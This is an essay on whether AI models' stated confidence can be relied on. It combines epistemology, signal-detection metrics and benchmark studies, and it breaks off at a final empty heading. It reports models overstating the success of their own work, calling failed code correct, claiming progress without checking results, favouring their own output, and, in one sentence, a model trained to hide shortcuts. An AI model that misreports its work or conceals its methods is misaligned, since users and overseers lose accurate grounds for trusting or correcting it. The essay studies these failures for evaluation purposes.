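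One of his examples is an eye test. The letters on the chart get smaller until the patient thinks he is only guessing, yet year after year he reads that line correctly. His eyes are reliable at that size, but he doesn't know it, and sharper eyes would not give him that knowledge. The optician, who has his records, has better grounds for relying on his answers than he does.

Sosa also divides competence into three parts, which Carter illustrates with driving in *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*. A driver has a basic skill, which she keeps even when she is asleep or drunk. To drive well, she must also be in proper shape (awake and sober) and in a suitable situation, such as on a dry, well-lit road. A drunk driver needs the ability to recognise that she is in no state to use her skill, and more driving lessons would not necessarily give her that. Similarly, a model that is good at tax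 law may be asked about a rule that changed after its training ended. Training it on more of the old law would not help it notice that the question lies outside what it knows.

A competence can also be far from perfect. Carter points out that a baseball player may count as a competent hitter if he hits the ball safely about 30% of the time. Someone who relies on a competent performer therefore still has reason to ask which attempts are likely to succeed.

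Carter applies Sosa's two levels to trust. He treats trusting someone as an attempt that succeeds if the person takes care of things as expected. In his example, Inspector Pazzi is trying to catch an art thief and relies on Dr Fell, a museum curator who has always been trustworthy. The thief turns out to be Fell's lover. Fell tosses a coin to decide whether to betray Pazzi, and it lands in Pazzi's favour. Pazzi trusted competently, but his trust succeeded because of the coin. Carter's lower level, "apt" trust, excludes this kind of luck by requiring success through competence. The higher level, "convictive" trust, adds a competent assessment of the risk of trusting.

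These levels describe the person who trusts, not the person she trusts, and Carter limits his account to trust between people. If it extends to AI, it supports requiring the user to be able to tell when relying on an answer is too risky. She usually needs help to do this, but a hospital's own tests or a separate program could provide it. Carter's account is therefore a good argument that someone must supply second-order information, but a weaker one that the model must.

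### Why not a third level?

Hilary Kornblith, one of Sosa's best-known critics, argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that the usual reason for requiring people to reflect on their beliefs is self-defeating. The reason is that the process behind a belief may be unreliable, but the process behind the reflection may be unreliable too. If that possibility made the belief unacceptable, it would also make the reflection unacceptable, and reflecting on the reflection would have the same problem. Kornblith also draws on psychological research to argue that reflection often makes people more confident in their mistakes instead of correcting them.

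This is a serious objection to the demand that a system approve each of its judgements before anyone may rely on it. But a user who wants to know which answers to check needs only that the model's confidence differ between right and wrong answers, which an outsider can test. If a tester with an answer key finds that 57 of the 60 answers marked "95%" are right, she doesn't need to ask the model how sure it is about its percentages. Her key may contain mistakes, but another tester can look for them. This stops the regress for practical purposes, without giving certainty.

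The tester's result covers only the kinds of question she asked. On an unfamiliar subject, the model can usually express doubt about its confidence figure by changing the figure, without a third-level signal such as "don't rely on my percentages here". If it is giving 70% confidence but has reason to think that such answers are right only 40% of the time on this subject, it should give 40%. If it thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 40% or 100%, the average is 70%, which is the correct figure for a user deciding whether to accept one answer. The answer itself can't be adjusted in this way, since no change to the word "Canberra" would turn it into a 60% chance of Canberra. This is a reason to require two levels and not three.

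An exception to this argument is anyone who accepts many answers at once, because they need more than a single figure. If a hospital accepts 100 answers at a dependable 70%, it can expect about 70 to be right. If the 70% is itself uncertain in the same way for every answer, the hospital may get about 40 right answers or all 100, and it has reason to plan for the worse case. A third level can also help in training, as it did when small models learned partly from predicting how faithful their own confidence scores were. These are good reasons to measure the third level sometimes, but a user with a tested confidence figure for one answer can decide without it.

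### Separating self-assessment from skill

If self-assessment came automatically with skill at a task, nobody would need to require or test it separately. Psychologists can examine whether it does by comparing meta-d′, which measures how informative confidence is, with d′, which measures skill at the task.

Suppose a model reads sentences and has to decide whether someone has deleted a "the" from each. Its hit rate is the share of altered sentences that it calls altered. Its false-alarm rate is the share of intact sentences that it calls altered. Then

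d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell-shaped normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.16 becomes about −1. A model with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 therefore has a d′ of about 2.

Unlike the share of right answers, d′ is meant to be unaffected by a preference for one answer. If the model distinguished the sentences as well as before but needed less evidence to answer "altered", its hit rate might rise to 0.98 and its false-alarm rate to 0.50. With equal numbers of altered and intact sentences, it would now get 74% right instead of 84%, but its d′ would still be about 2.

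The theory behind d′ assumes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence that it is altered. The evidence from altered and intact sentences forms two overlapping bell curves whose centres are d′ apart. The model answers "altered" when the evidence passes a cutoff. An answer is more likely to be right when the evidence is far from the cutoff, so an ideal observer would base its confidence on that distance. With a d′ of 2 and a cutoff halfway between the curves, the observer might give high confidence whenever the evidence was more than one standard deviation from the cutoff. It would then give high confidence to 59% of its right answers and 14% of its wrong ones.

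A real model with the same d′ might give high confidence to 59% of its right answers and 31% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer would produce those two rates if its d′ were only 1.2, so the model's meta-d′ is 1.2. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1.2/2 = 0.6. The model is as good as the ideal observer at spotting altered sentences, but it loses some of the available information when it judges its own answers.

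### Three models on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean gave three models this task and two others. One was to decide whether a sentence or part of a sentence was positive or negative, and the other was to decide whether a sentence came from speech or writing. Each model judged 20,000 items in the positive-or-negative task and 10,000 in each of the other two, with one item per conversation, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

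| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
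| Deleted "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The positive-or-negative task provides the clearest evidence that models can be equally good at a task but differ in how well they judge their own answers. GPT-5 and DeepSeek performed equally well on it, but as measured by the ratio, GPT-5's confidence used 86% of the available information and DeepSeek's used 69%. DeepSeek was the best of the three models at the speech-or-writing task but the worst at judging its answers.

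The table also helps to separate a model's weakness from a task's difficulty. GPT-5's AUROC fell from 0.87 on the positive-or-negative task to 0.73 on the speech-or-writing task, while its ratio hardly changed. Its AUROC probably fell because the second task gave it less information, not because GPT-5 became worse at using that information. Across the nine results, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9.

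The lower AUROC still matters to users. Mistral's ratio of 0.69 on the deleted-word task means its confidence used a fair share of the little information it had, but with an AUROC of 0.55, that confidence would hardly help anyone find its errors. AUROC is therefore better evidence about whether the signals are useful, even though the ratio is better evidence about whether self-assessment is a separate ability.

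Ratios also depend on how researchers measure a model's confidence. In work described in a survey by Liu and colleagues, models that rated their confidence from 0 to 100 used just three values for more than 75% of their responses. A scale from 0 to 20 gave consistently better ratios. Ratios from stated confidence ran from about 0.62 to 0.92, while another team got about 0.85 to 1.05 from the probabilities models assigned to their answers. The two teams tested different models, so the comparison is loose, but part of the shortfall may come from how models report their confidence. Outside the positive-or-negative task, Mistral used essentially two of the five points on Servajean and Servajean's scale.

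Better reasoning also doesn't necessarily bring better self-assessment. In a study by Sha and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, long written reasoning improved models' performance on digit-manipulation tasks but made them worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In some model families, the smallest reasoning models were the best at this. The study covers only one narrow type of task.

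### When one kind of error is risky

Servajean and Servajean also tested whether models act on their uncertainty when they aren't asked to report it. They repeated the three tasks without confidence ratings, and in some prompts they warned the model that one of the two answers carried a high risk. A model that responds sensibly should move its cutoff so that it gives the risky answer only on stronger evidence.

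GPT-5 did this in every task. On the positive-or-negative task, where a cutoff of 0 is halfway between the two curves, its cutoff moved from 0.25 without a warning to −0.63 when it was warned that one answer was risky. With a d′ of 3.24, this shift would reduce the share of cases in which it wrongly gave the risky answer from about 9% to 1%, and raise the share in which it wrongly gave the safe answer from about 3% to 16%.

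The other two models were less consistent. Each had six chances to respond to a warning, and together they shifted clearly in seven of the twelve cases. DeepSeek did not shift significantly when one of the answers on the deleted-word task became risky, and neither did Mistral in one version of the speech-or-writing task.

A model could follow such a warning without any self-knowledge by randomly switching some of its risky answers to safe ones. But random switching would make it worse at distinguishing the two kinds of sentence, which would lower its d′. In 23 of the 27 comparisons between prompts, d′ showed no clear change. This suggests the models mostly switched answers for which the evidence was weak, as a model would if it could tell which of its answers were doubtful. GPT-5 was an exception on the deleted-word task, where its d′ differed by about 40% between prompts.

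### How often leading models guess

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests current ones with AA-Omniscience, which measures whether a model declines questions it cannot answer correctly, a simpler form of self-assessment. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models could not search for the answers and were told to answer only if they were confident, because declining was better than being wrong.

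Another model then graded the replies. One question asked for the heating value of a fuel called coal coke, to one decimal place. "24.8" counted as correct, "25" as partly correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a statement that the model wasn't certain as no attempt. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. It can be read as a guessing rate, or how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. A net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly.

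In October 2026 the firm introduced a harder version without the questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The lowest guessing rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports much higher rates, 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

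GPT-6.2 Astra is also one of the most knowledgeable models. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate, with 79% of questions right. Its net score is 67, so it must get about 12% of the questions wrong. That is about 57% of the 21% it doesn't get right, close to Astra's rate. The two most knowledgeable models therefore guess on more than half of the questions they cannot answer correctly.

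A high guessing rate can look worse than it is, because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. Fable 5.2 gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. A model with 30% accuracy and a guessing rate of only 20% would give 14.

### Caution without self-knowledge

A low guessing rate can also be misleading. Suppose a model would get 75% of all questions right if it answered them, but declines nine out of ten at random. Out of 1,000 questions, it answers 100 and gets 75 right and 25 wrong. Its guessing rate is 25/925, or 2.7%, which is lower than Argon's. But its choice of which questions to answer is unrelated to whether it would get them right, so a user who gets an answer still faces a 25% chance of error.

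Some very small models may be close to this. Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest guessing rate on the original version, at 1%. A model that small probably knows few of the answers to questions written for experts. It could get that rate by declining almost everything, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether it has excellent self-knowledge.

The scoring does not fully solve the problem. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have had a net score of 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. Refusing everything is a much worse strategy now that the best net score is 67. But the firm's overall Intelligence Index weights accuracy at 10% and avoiding guesses separately at 5%. A model that refused every question would get full marks for avoiding guesses.

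Accuracy helps to distinguish self-knowledge from blanket caution, because a model that can identify its doubtful answers can decline as often as a cautious one and lose fewer right answers. If Model B declined the 40 answers it marks "45%", it would keep 57 right answers and have a guessing rate of 7%. If it declined 40 at random, it would keep 45 right answers on average and have a guessing rate of about 27%.

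Published results for the original version allow a similar check on Argon. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), it had 50% accuracy and a guessing rate of 15%, so it gave about 7 or 8 wrong answers per 100 questions. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about 87% of the answers it gave were right. If it had declined questions at random, it would have got about 87% right by answering all of them. That is very unlikely, because the best accuracy of any model on that version was 67%. Argon must have mostly declined questions it was less likely to get right, although it might have recognised them by an obscure topic and not by anything inside itself.

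In the same results, GPT-6 Astra had 63% accuracy and a guessing rate of 51%. Per 100 questions, it gave 13 more right answers than Argon and about 11 more wrong ones, and the net scores were 43 for Astra and 42 for Argon. Argon could be better at recognising its errors, or the two could be equally good at it and differ only in how sure they have to be before they answer. A model's guessing rate depends on both this cutoff and its self-knowledge. A single figure does not describe even one model, since Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 4% for Carbon at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

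Changes between models can be more informative. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. Suppose the older model had 60% accuracy. If it had reached a 51% guessing rate by declining more questions at random, its accuracy would have fallen to about 45%. GPT-6 Astra would have needed much more knowledge to make up for that loss, so it more likely became better at choosing which questions to decline.

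The test may still underrate models that express their doubt in words. The grader records no attempt only when a reply contains no answer, so if 28.0 is wrong, "probably 28.0, but check" would apparently count as a wrong guess, just as a confident "28.0" would. A model could therefore have a high guessing rate and still have good second-order reliability, if its wrong answers came with suitable warnings. A tester could check this by asking GPT-6.2 Astra for its confidence in each answer and seeing whether it was lower for the wrong ones. She could also make Argon answer the questions it had declined. If it got many of them right, its caution would be depriving users of correct answers.

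## What evidence would justify relying on stated doubt

If a tester asks GPT-6.2 Astra how sure it is of each answer, she gets a second set of outputs from the same model. She still needs an answer key to find out whether the stated confidence predicts which answers are correct. It would save her a lot of work if the model could review its answers and report whether its confidence had been right.

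In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described what is wrong with this kind of check, using the example of a petrol gauge. Roxanne believes whatever her gauge shows, although she has never tested it or looked in the tank. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full, and because she can see that the gauge reads "full", she concludes that it was right this time. She does this every day until she has a long list of readings she has counted as correct, and infers that her gauge is reliable.

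Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem. Vogel raised it against reliabilism, which holds, roughly, that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If Roxanne's gauge is reliable, reliabilism seems to imply that each of her steps gives her knowledge, yet she has learned nothing about the gauge. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory that says people can learn from a source before they know it is reliable. On such a theory, someone could "confirm" her colour vision by noticing that the things that look red to her are red.

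Philosophers still disagree about which step is wrong. But a broken gauge would also have passed Roxanne's test, so passing is no evidence that her gauge works. Model C would pass the same way if it reviewed its 100 answers and approved them all.

A model can do a little better than a gauge, because it sometimes disagrees with its earlier answer and catches a mistake. But it can't catch an error it makes both times, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. Models may also judge their own work too kindly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any of the tasks, and the models preferred their own output to better human work.

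An earlier round of Epoch's test used only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Tests of that size can reveal a preference but not how common it is. Other evidence suggests the preference varies between models. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge code. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own code a chance of success 23 percentage points higher than it gave other models' code, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's code 19 points above its own. Both were too optimistic about other models' code as well as their own, so favouritism can't be the whole reason for their overconfidence.

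### What one report is worth

Suppose an outside tester has scored Model B from the opening example, and its user now sees "45%" beside a new answer. Before seeing the figure, she knew only that B gets 25% of such questions wrong. B attaches "45%" to 22 of its 25 wrong answers (88%) and to 18 of its 75 right ones (24%). It is therefore about 3.7 times as likely to attach "45%" to a wrong answer as to a right one (0.88/0.24), a number called the likelihood ratio.

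To apply it, she turns the 25% into odds of 25 to 75, or 1/3, and multiplies by 3.7. This gives odds of about 1.2 to 1, or a 55% chance of error. A "95%" has a likelihood ratio of 0.12/0.76, or 0.16, and lowers the chance of error from 25% to 5%. Model A's "75%" has a ratio of exactly 1, so the chance of error stays at 25%.

The chance of error implied by a stated confidence depends on how common errors are in the subject. If B got only 4% of questions wrong in an easy subject, and its likelihood ratios stayed the same, "45%" would raise the chance of error to just 13%. In a subject where B got 60% wrong, an answer marked "95%" would still have a 19% chance of being wrong. The ratios might also differ between subjects. She therefore needs to know how B performs on questions like hers, though a good record can still have more than one explanation.

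### A record that someone else has scored

The basic test is to collect answers the model marked as certain and have someone check them without using the model. Otherwise, the confidence might look accurate only because the model was used to check its own answers.

The number of answers checked limits what a tester can conclude. If a model's "certain" answers were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of finding no errors in 300 of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a tester who finds none can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when there are no errors, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of answers. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

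The limit holds only for the version of the model that was tested, and only if the 300 answers come from a random sample of the kind of questions the user will ask. The test also takes more than 300 questions if the model is seldom certain, about 900 if it says "certain" in one of every three answers.

Kaddour and colleagues scored models this way on longer work. Three models each attempted 100 programming tasks in which a typical solution changed 107 lines of code across four files. Another copy of the same model then read the finished code, without being able to run it, and estimated the chance that it was correct. The code counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests.

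| Model | Tasks solved | Average predicted chance | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The predicted chances in the table come from the models' reviews of finished code. A company that accepted all code with a predicted chance of at least 70% would have let through 72% of the failed attempts. Newer models have replaced these three, and 100 tasks leave the AUROCs imprecise (GPT's 0.58 could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.70). But the reviews described the failed code as correct and complete, so nobody could have learned from them of gaps as large as 73% against 35%.

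### Whether another model could judge as well

A model whose stated doubt has a good record may only be recognising questions that are hard for everyone. One test is to have a second model judge the same answers and see whether it tells right answers from wrong ones as well as the first does.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared two predictors of a model's stated confidence, the fame of the question's subject and whether the model had known the fact when first asked. The two predicted Claude's confidence about equally well, but fame was the better predictor for GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama. Models tended to give a confidence of 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among obscure subjects, they were slightly more confident about facts they knew, but knowing the fact explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence.

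Other models can be very good at predicting whether a model will answer correctly. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), two models of similar strength predicted each other's correctness about as well as their own. Qwen2.5-72B, a stronger model, was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B would be right.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that such comparisons hide some real self-knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the internal activity of either that model or another model as it read the question. At first, the model's own activity had little or no advantage. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions. An outsider that predicted the other model's success from its own would therefore be right about 80% of the time without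 knowing anything about the other model.

They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, where this strategy always fails. On factual questions, a model's own activity now predicted its success about 5% better, and did so in all nine comparisons. On mathematics questions, it still had no advantage. They think the difference arises because recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored.

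The models were small, though a larger one showed the same trends. The classifiers also read internal activity, and a model might not express that information when asked how sure it is. The experiment gives reason to expect models to have a small amount of private information about facts and perhaps none about calculations.

If a model fails this test, its user could get equally good warnings from another model, and perhaps better ones from a stronger model. She has the most reason to want the private information when she is already using the strongest model available.

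### New subjects and longer tasks

The model may also have learned which questions are hard on a particular kind of test, so its confidence might be a poor guide elsewhere. Evaluators can check this by scoring its confidence on subjects and task lengths that were not in its training or the original record.

Even the direction of the error can change between settings. Liu and colleagues cite one study in which models were underconfident on a coaching task and another in which they were overconfident on most of the tasks tested. Someone who had learned to add ten points to a model's confidence in one setting could therefore make it less accurate in another. Xuan and colleagues found that models that answer questions about images were poorly calibrated across a range of tasks, though models that reasoned with the images did consistently better.

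Task length also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) began with 1,140 short programming tasks and asked each model to estimate its chance of success before attempting each one. Every model was overconfident, but most were somewhat better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable models weren't generally better at this, although newer Claude models were better than older ones.

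They then gave ten models longer tasks, with up to 70 uses of software tools, and asked for a new estimate after each use. Only four of the ten separated success from failure significantly better at the end than at the first step, even though they had more information about the problem by then. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

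Kaddour and colleagues' AUROCs were also higher before the work than after it for all three models, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. One of their cases suggests how seeing the work could mislead a model. The task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before any code existed, the model gave a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk, which was finding the exact name of a setting inside another program. After reading the finished code, which looked sensible but failed, it gave 82%.

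A more recent result points the other way. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which act in an environment rather than only write. Before starting, the models generally expected to complete nearly everything. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, and all eight judged their results more accurately afterwards than they had predicted them. They still overestimated what they had completed, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy after the task was between 9 and 35 percentage points.

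The two findings may be compatible. An agent moving objects can often look at where they are, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could not run the code they read. If this difference explains the findings, looking back helps when the model can observe the result and may do harm when it can observe only something that resembles a good result. A user would need a track record from tasks that give the model as much feedback as her own do.

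### Reasons to change its mind

A model could have a good average record even if its confidence didn't respond to evidence about the case at hand and depended, for example, only on the topic. A tester can check for this by introducing a defeater, such as proof that the model has just failed at a similar task, and seeing whether its confidence falls.

Barkan and colleagues did this by offering models nine work contracts, one after another. Each contract was for a short programming task, and the model earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. After every contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and it could still see all the earlier results.

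By the ninth contract, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time, although it had been failing about half the time. GPT-4.1's predictions hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less overconfident but no better at predicting which contracts it would fail. Liu and colleagues cite another study in which models, unlike people, had trouble adjusting their confidence to their past performance.

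Falling confidence is not enough to pass this test, because confidence might fall whether or not a run is failing. Kaddour and colleagues asked models for estimates when they were 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through a task. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% to 37% and then to 17%. It dropped slightly more in the runs that succeeded than in those that failed, so the drop is not evidence that the model was detecting its mistakes. Its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate dropped from 67% to 47%, which improved its calibration by bringing it nearer to the true success rate of 35%. But its AUROC stayed at 0.53, so stopping the runs with the lowest estimates would have worked little better than stopping runs at random.

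They found a similar effect when they told reviewers to search for bugs before giving an estimate. GPT's estimates fell by 11 or 12 points whether or not the code worked, with no significant difference between the two groups. Rescaling its original estimates would have calibrated them much better than the bug search did. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failures and 5 for successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Larger drops for failures are what you would expect if the reviewers were responding to real bugs, but with 100 tasks, neither model's difference was statistically significant.

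In one success, a Claude-like model raised a specific objection to a one-line change that added a new field to a library catalogue's searches. One reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of working, but it failed. Another reviewer, told to find bugs, had given it a 25% chance after noticing that a different part of the program would leave the field out of the results.

A missing fact can also be a defeater. A doctor choosing a dose should become less sure if the notes don't give the patient's weight. Liu and colleagues describe a set of medical questions, MetaMedQA, that tests for this by including fictional concepts, badly formed questions and altered answers. A model that knows a lot of medicine can fail by choosing the most plausible option when none is right. Liu and colleagues count the MetaMedQA study among those that found models unable to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but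 add that results in this area are mixed.

Ordinary medical exams can't reveal whether a model stays confident when a question is unanswerable, because they normally include a right answer among the options. A better test would use pairs of questions that are identical except that one lacks the right option or a necessary fact. If the model states 90% confidence on both, its confidence reflects how familiar the question looks rather than whether it can be answered.

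Current models can still mistake a sign of a flawed experiment for a result. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra limited the length of their replies so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, where a careful researcher would have suspected the set-up.

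### Pressure and rewards

A model's doubt may also depend on who it is talking to. It might drop an answer whenever a user objects, or keep one because the answer is its own. In either case, its confidence would vary with something unrelated to whether the answer is right.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the answer the same and changed only who had supposedly given it. Models were consistently more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Some wrong answers received almost no confidence when attributed to the user and up to 60% when attributed to the model. This increase did not clearly differ between right and wrong answers, so it wasn't a sign that an answer was more likely to be right.

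In a debate experiment by Prasad and Nguyen that Liu and colleagues describe, models argued against each other and estimated their chances of winning. Only one side could win, so the two estimates should have added up to 100%. Instead, both sides could be highly confident at once, and their confidence tended to rise as the debate went on.

To test whether a model's stated confidence is stable, a tester could reply "I think that's wrong" to each of 100 answers without giving a reason. If the model's confidence fell by ten points every time, the answers would keep their ranking and a user could still find the doubtful ones. If it fell to 50% for every answer, the user could no longer tell which were more doubtful. The tester should then give good reasons for some of the objections, because a model that never changed its confidence would pass the first half of the test even if it ignored evidence.

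Training can apply pressure over a much longer period. A developer who penalises doubt may only teach the model to hide it, just as Google's accidental penalty taught a model to hide shortcuts. Developers can reward accurate confidence instead, but the reward has to take the right form.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right, and its developer trains it with a penalty equal to the gap between its stated confidence and the outcome, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. If it reports 60%, the penalty is 0.4 when it is right and 0.6 when it is wrong, which averages 0.48. If it reports 100%, the penalty is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.40, so the model learns to overstate its confidence.

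Squaring the gap corrects this. The average loss is now 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 for reporting 60%, and still 0.40 for reporting 100%. In general, if the true chance is p and the model reports q, its average loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The squared version is the Brier score.

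A model could still avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. The developer can prevent this by also giving 1 point for a right answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, an honest report then scores p − p(1 − p), or p², on average. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average and a deliberately wrong one scores 0, so the model scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true confidence. Kaddour and colleagues cite work by Damani and colleagues (2025) that added calibration rewards to reinforcement learning.

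A scoring rule can reward a model only on questions whose answers the developer can check, and later training may undo the rule's effects. The user therefore still needs test results for the finished model.

### Conduct that fits the words

A model could learn to add accurate-sounding doubts to its answers without using them for anything. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, argue that a system's tracking of its own state counts as metacognition only if the result is available to guide what the system does next. A model that is 40% sure of a fact should look it up if it can. If it can't, it should decline to answer or ask for help when an error would be serious.

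*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two long runs in which agents reviewed their own work and identified many of the problems that expert reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same unpromising directions. They can't have been short of resources, since both runs ended with more than half the budget unspent and hours left before the deadline.

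Readers could still learn from the caveats what was wrong. But someone who relies on an agent to do the work also needs it to act on its doubts.

An agent can also express confidence before checking its work. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent trying to improve a learning program reported that its work was "in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the standard method it was trying to beat had scored 3,395. It said this after changing some code or starting a job, without first running a simple comparison. An observer could have discounted its optimism by noticing that it hadn't checked its results.

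Barkan and colleagues' contracts allow a more exact test. A contract that pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure is worth taking, on average, if the chance of success is above 50%. After the researchers adjusted for each model's risk aversion, all the models' decisions were roughly consistent with the chances they stated. This is good evidence that the stated chances were related to how the models made decisions.

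Acting in line with their stated confidence was not enough to make the models money. A model that gives itself a 70% chance of success on every contract will accept them all and expect to earn 40 cents on each. If its true chance is 50%, it will earn nothing on average. Its decisions match its stated confidence, but both are wrong. Testing for that match can therefore add to a record of stated confidence scored against outcomes, but can't replace one.

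Claude Sonnet 3.5's decisions were better than its stated estimates of success. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of what it was offered, and its profits had risen, although its estimates had fallen much less than its acceptance rate. Turning down contracts at random would have gained it nothing, because the ones it kept would still have failed half the time. Its profits rose because it had a weak ability to tell good contracts from bad ones and had become willing to refuse some. Barkan and colleagues attribute the refusals to risk aversion. Users of such a model might learn more from which tasks it declines than from the probabilities it states.

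### How much each use requires

Few uses need every test. The worse an error would be, the longer the record a user needs before she stops checking answers that the model marks as certain. If an error is as bad as doing 10 checks, she can stop once she knows that fewer than 1 in 10 of these answers are wrong, and 30 error-free answers are enough for that. If it is as bad as 100 checks, she needs about 300. In general, she needs roughly three times as many error-free answers as the number of checks that would be as bad as one error.

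Someone who uses a model to answer questions about films or settle arguments over a quiz could therefore build up a sufficient record in a few evenings. It wouldn't matter if the model was only recognising hard questions, since that works well enough for a quiz. She would have to build a new record if she started asking about her tax return.

A company that gives a model long programming jobs needs a record from jobs of that length, and it should check how the model behaves when unsure. The company can make up for the model's poor self-assessment by running its own tests on the code. It shouldn't rely on agreement among several models. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, three models predicted whether an attempt at a task would succeed before work on it began. They agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

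Medical use requires nearly all of these tests. Patients' notes leave out important facts, so the model has to become less sure when something is missing. It also has to be tested under pushback, because doctors and patients will argue with it. A hospital's patients may differ from those in the published tests, so the hospital needs its own record of the model's performance. Comparing the model with another is less urgent, because the hospital can use the other model if it is the better judge.

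If an error could kill someone and counts as being as bad as doing 100,000 checks, the same rule calls for about 300,000 error-free answers on similar cases. A hospital is unlikely to collect that many before the developer replaces the model, so "certain" can't justify skipping the check for such decisions. A radiologist who will look at every scan anyway can still use stated doubt to decide which scans to read first and which to show a colleague. A likelihood ratio of 3.7 would be useful for that. A mistaken "certain" would mean a delay or a missed second opinion for the patient, but the radiologist would still look at the scan.

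## Whether people can use stated doubt, and who vouches for it

A radiologist can act on a model's doubt about a scan because she can read the scan herself. Many users can't check a model's answers this way. In the opening example, the user caught all 22 errors among Model B's "45%" answers because checking always gave her the right answer. If she could only replace those 40 answers with her own guesses, and 40% of her guesses were right, she would get 16 right, while B got 18. Acting on B's confidence figures would then leave her worse off, even though the figures would be as good as before.

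### Confidence scores and final decisions

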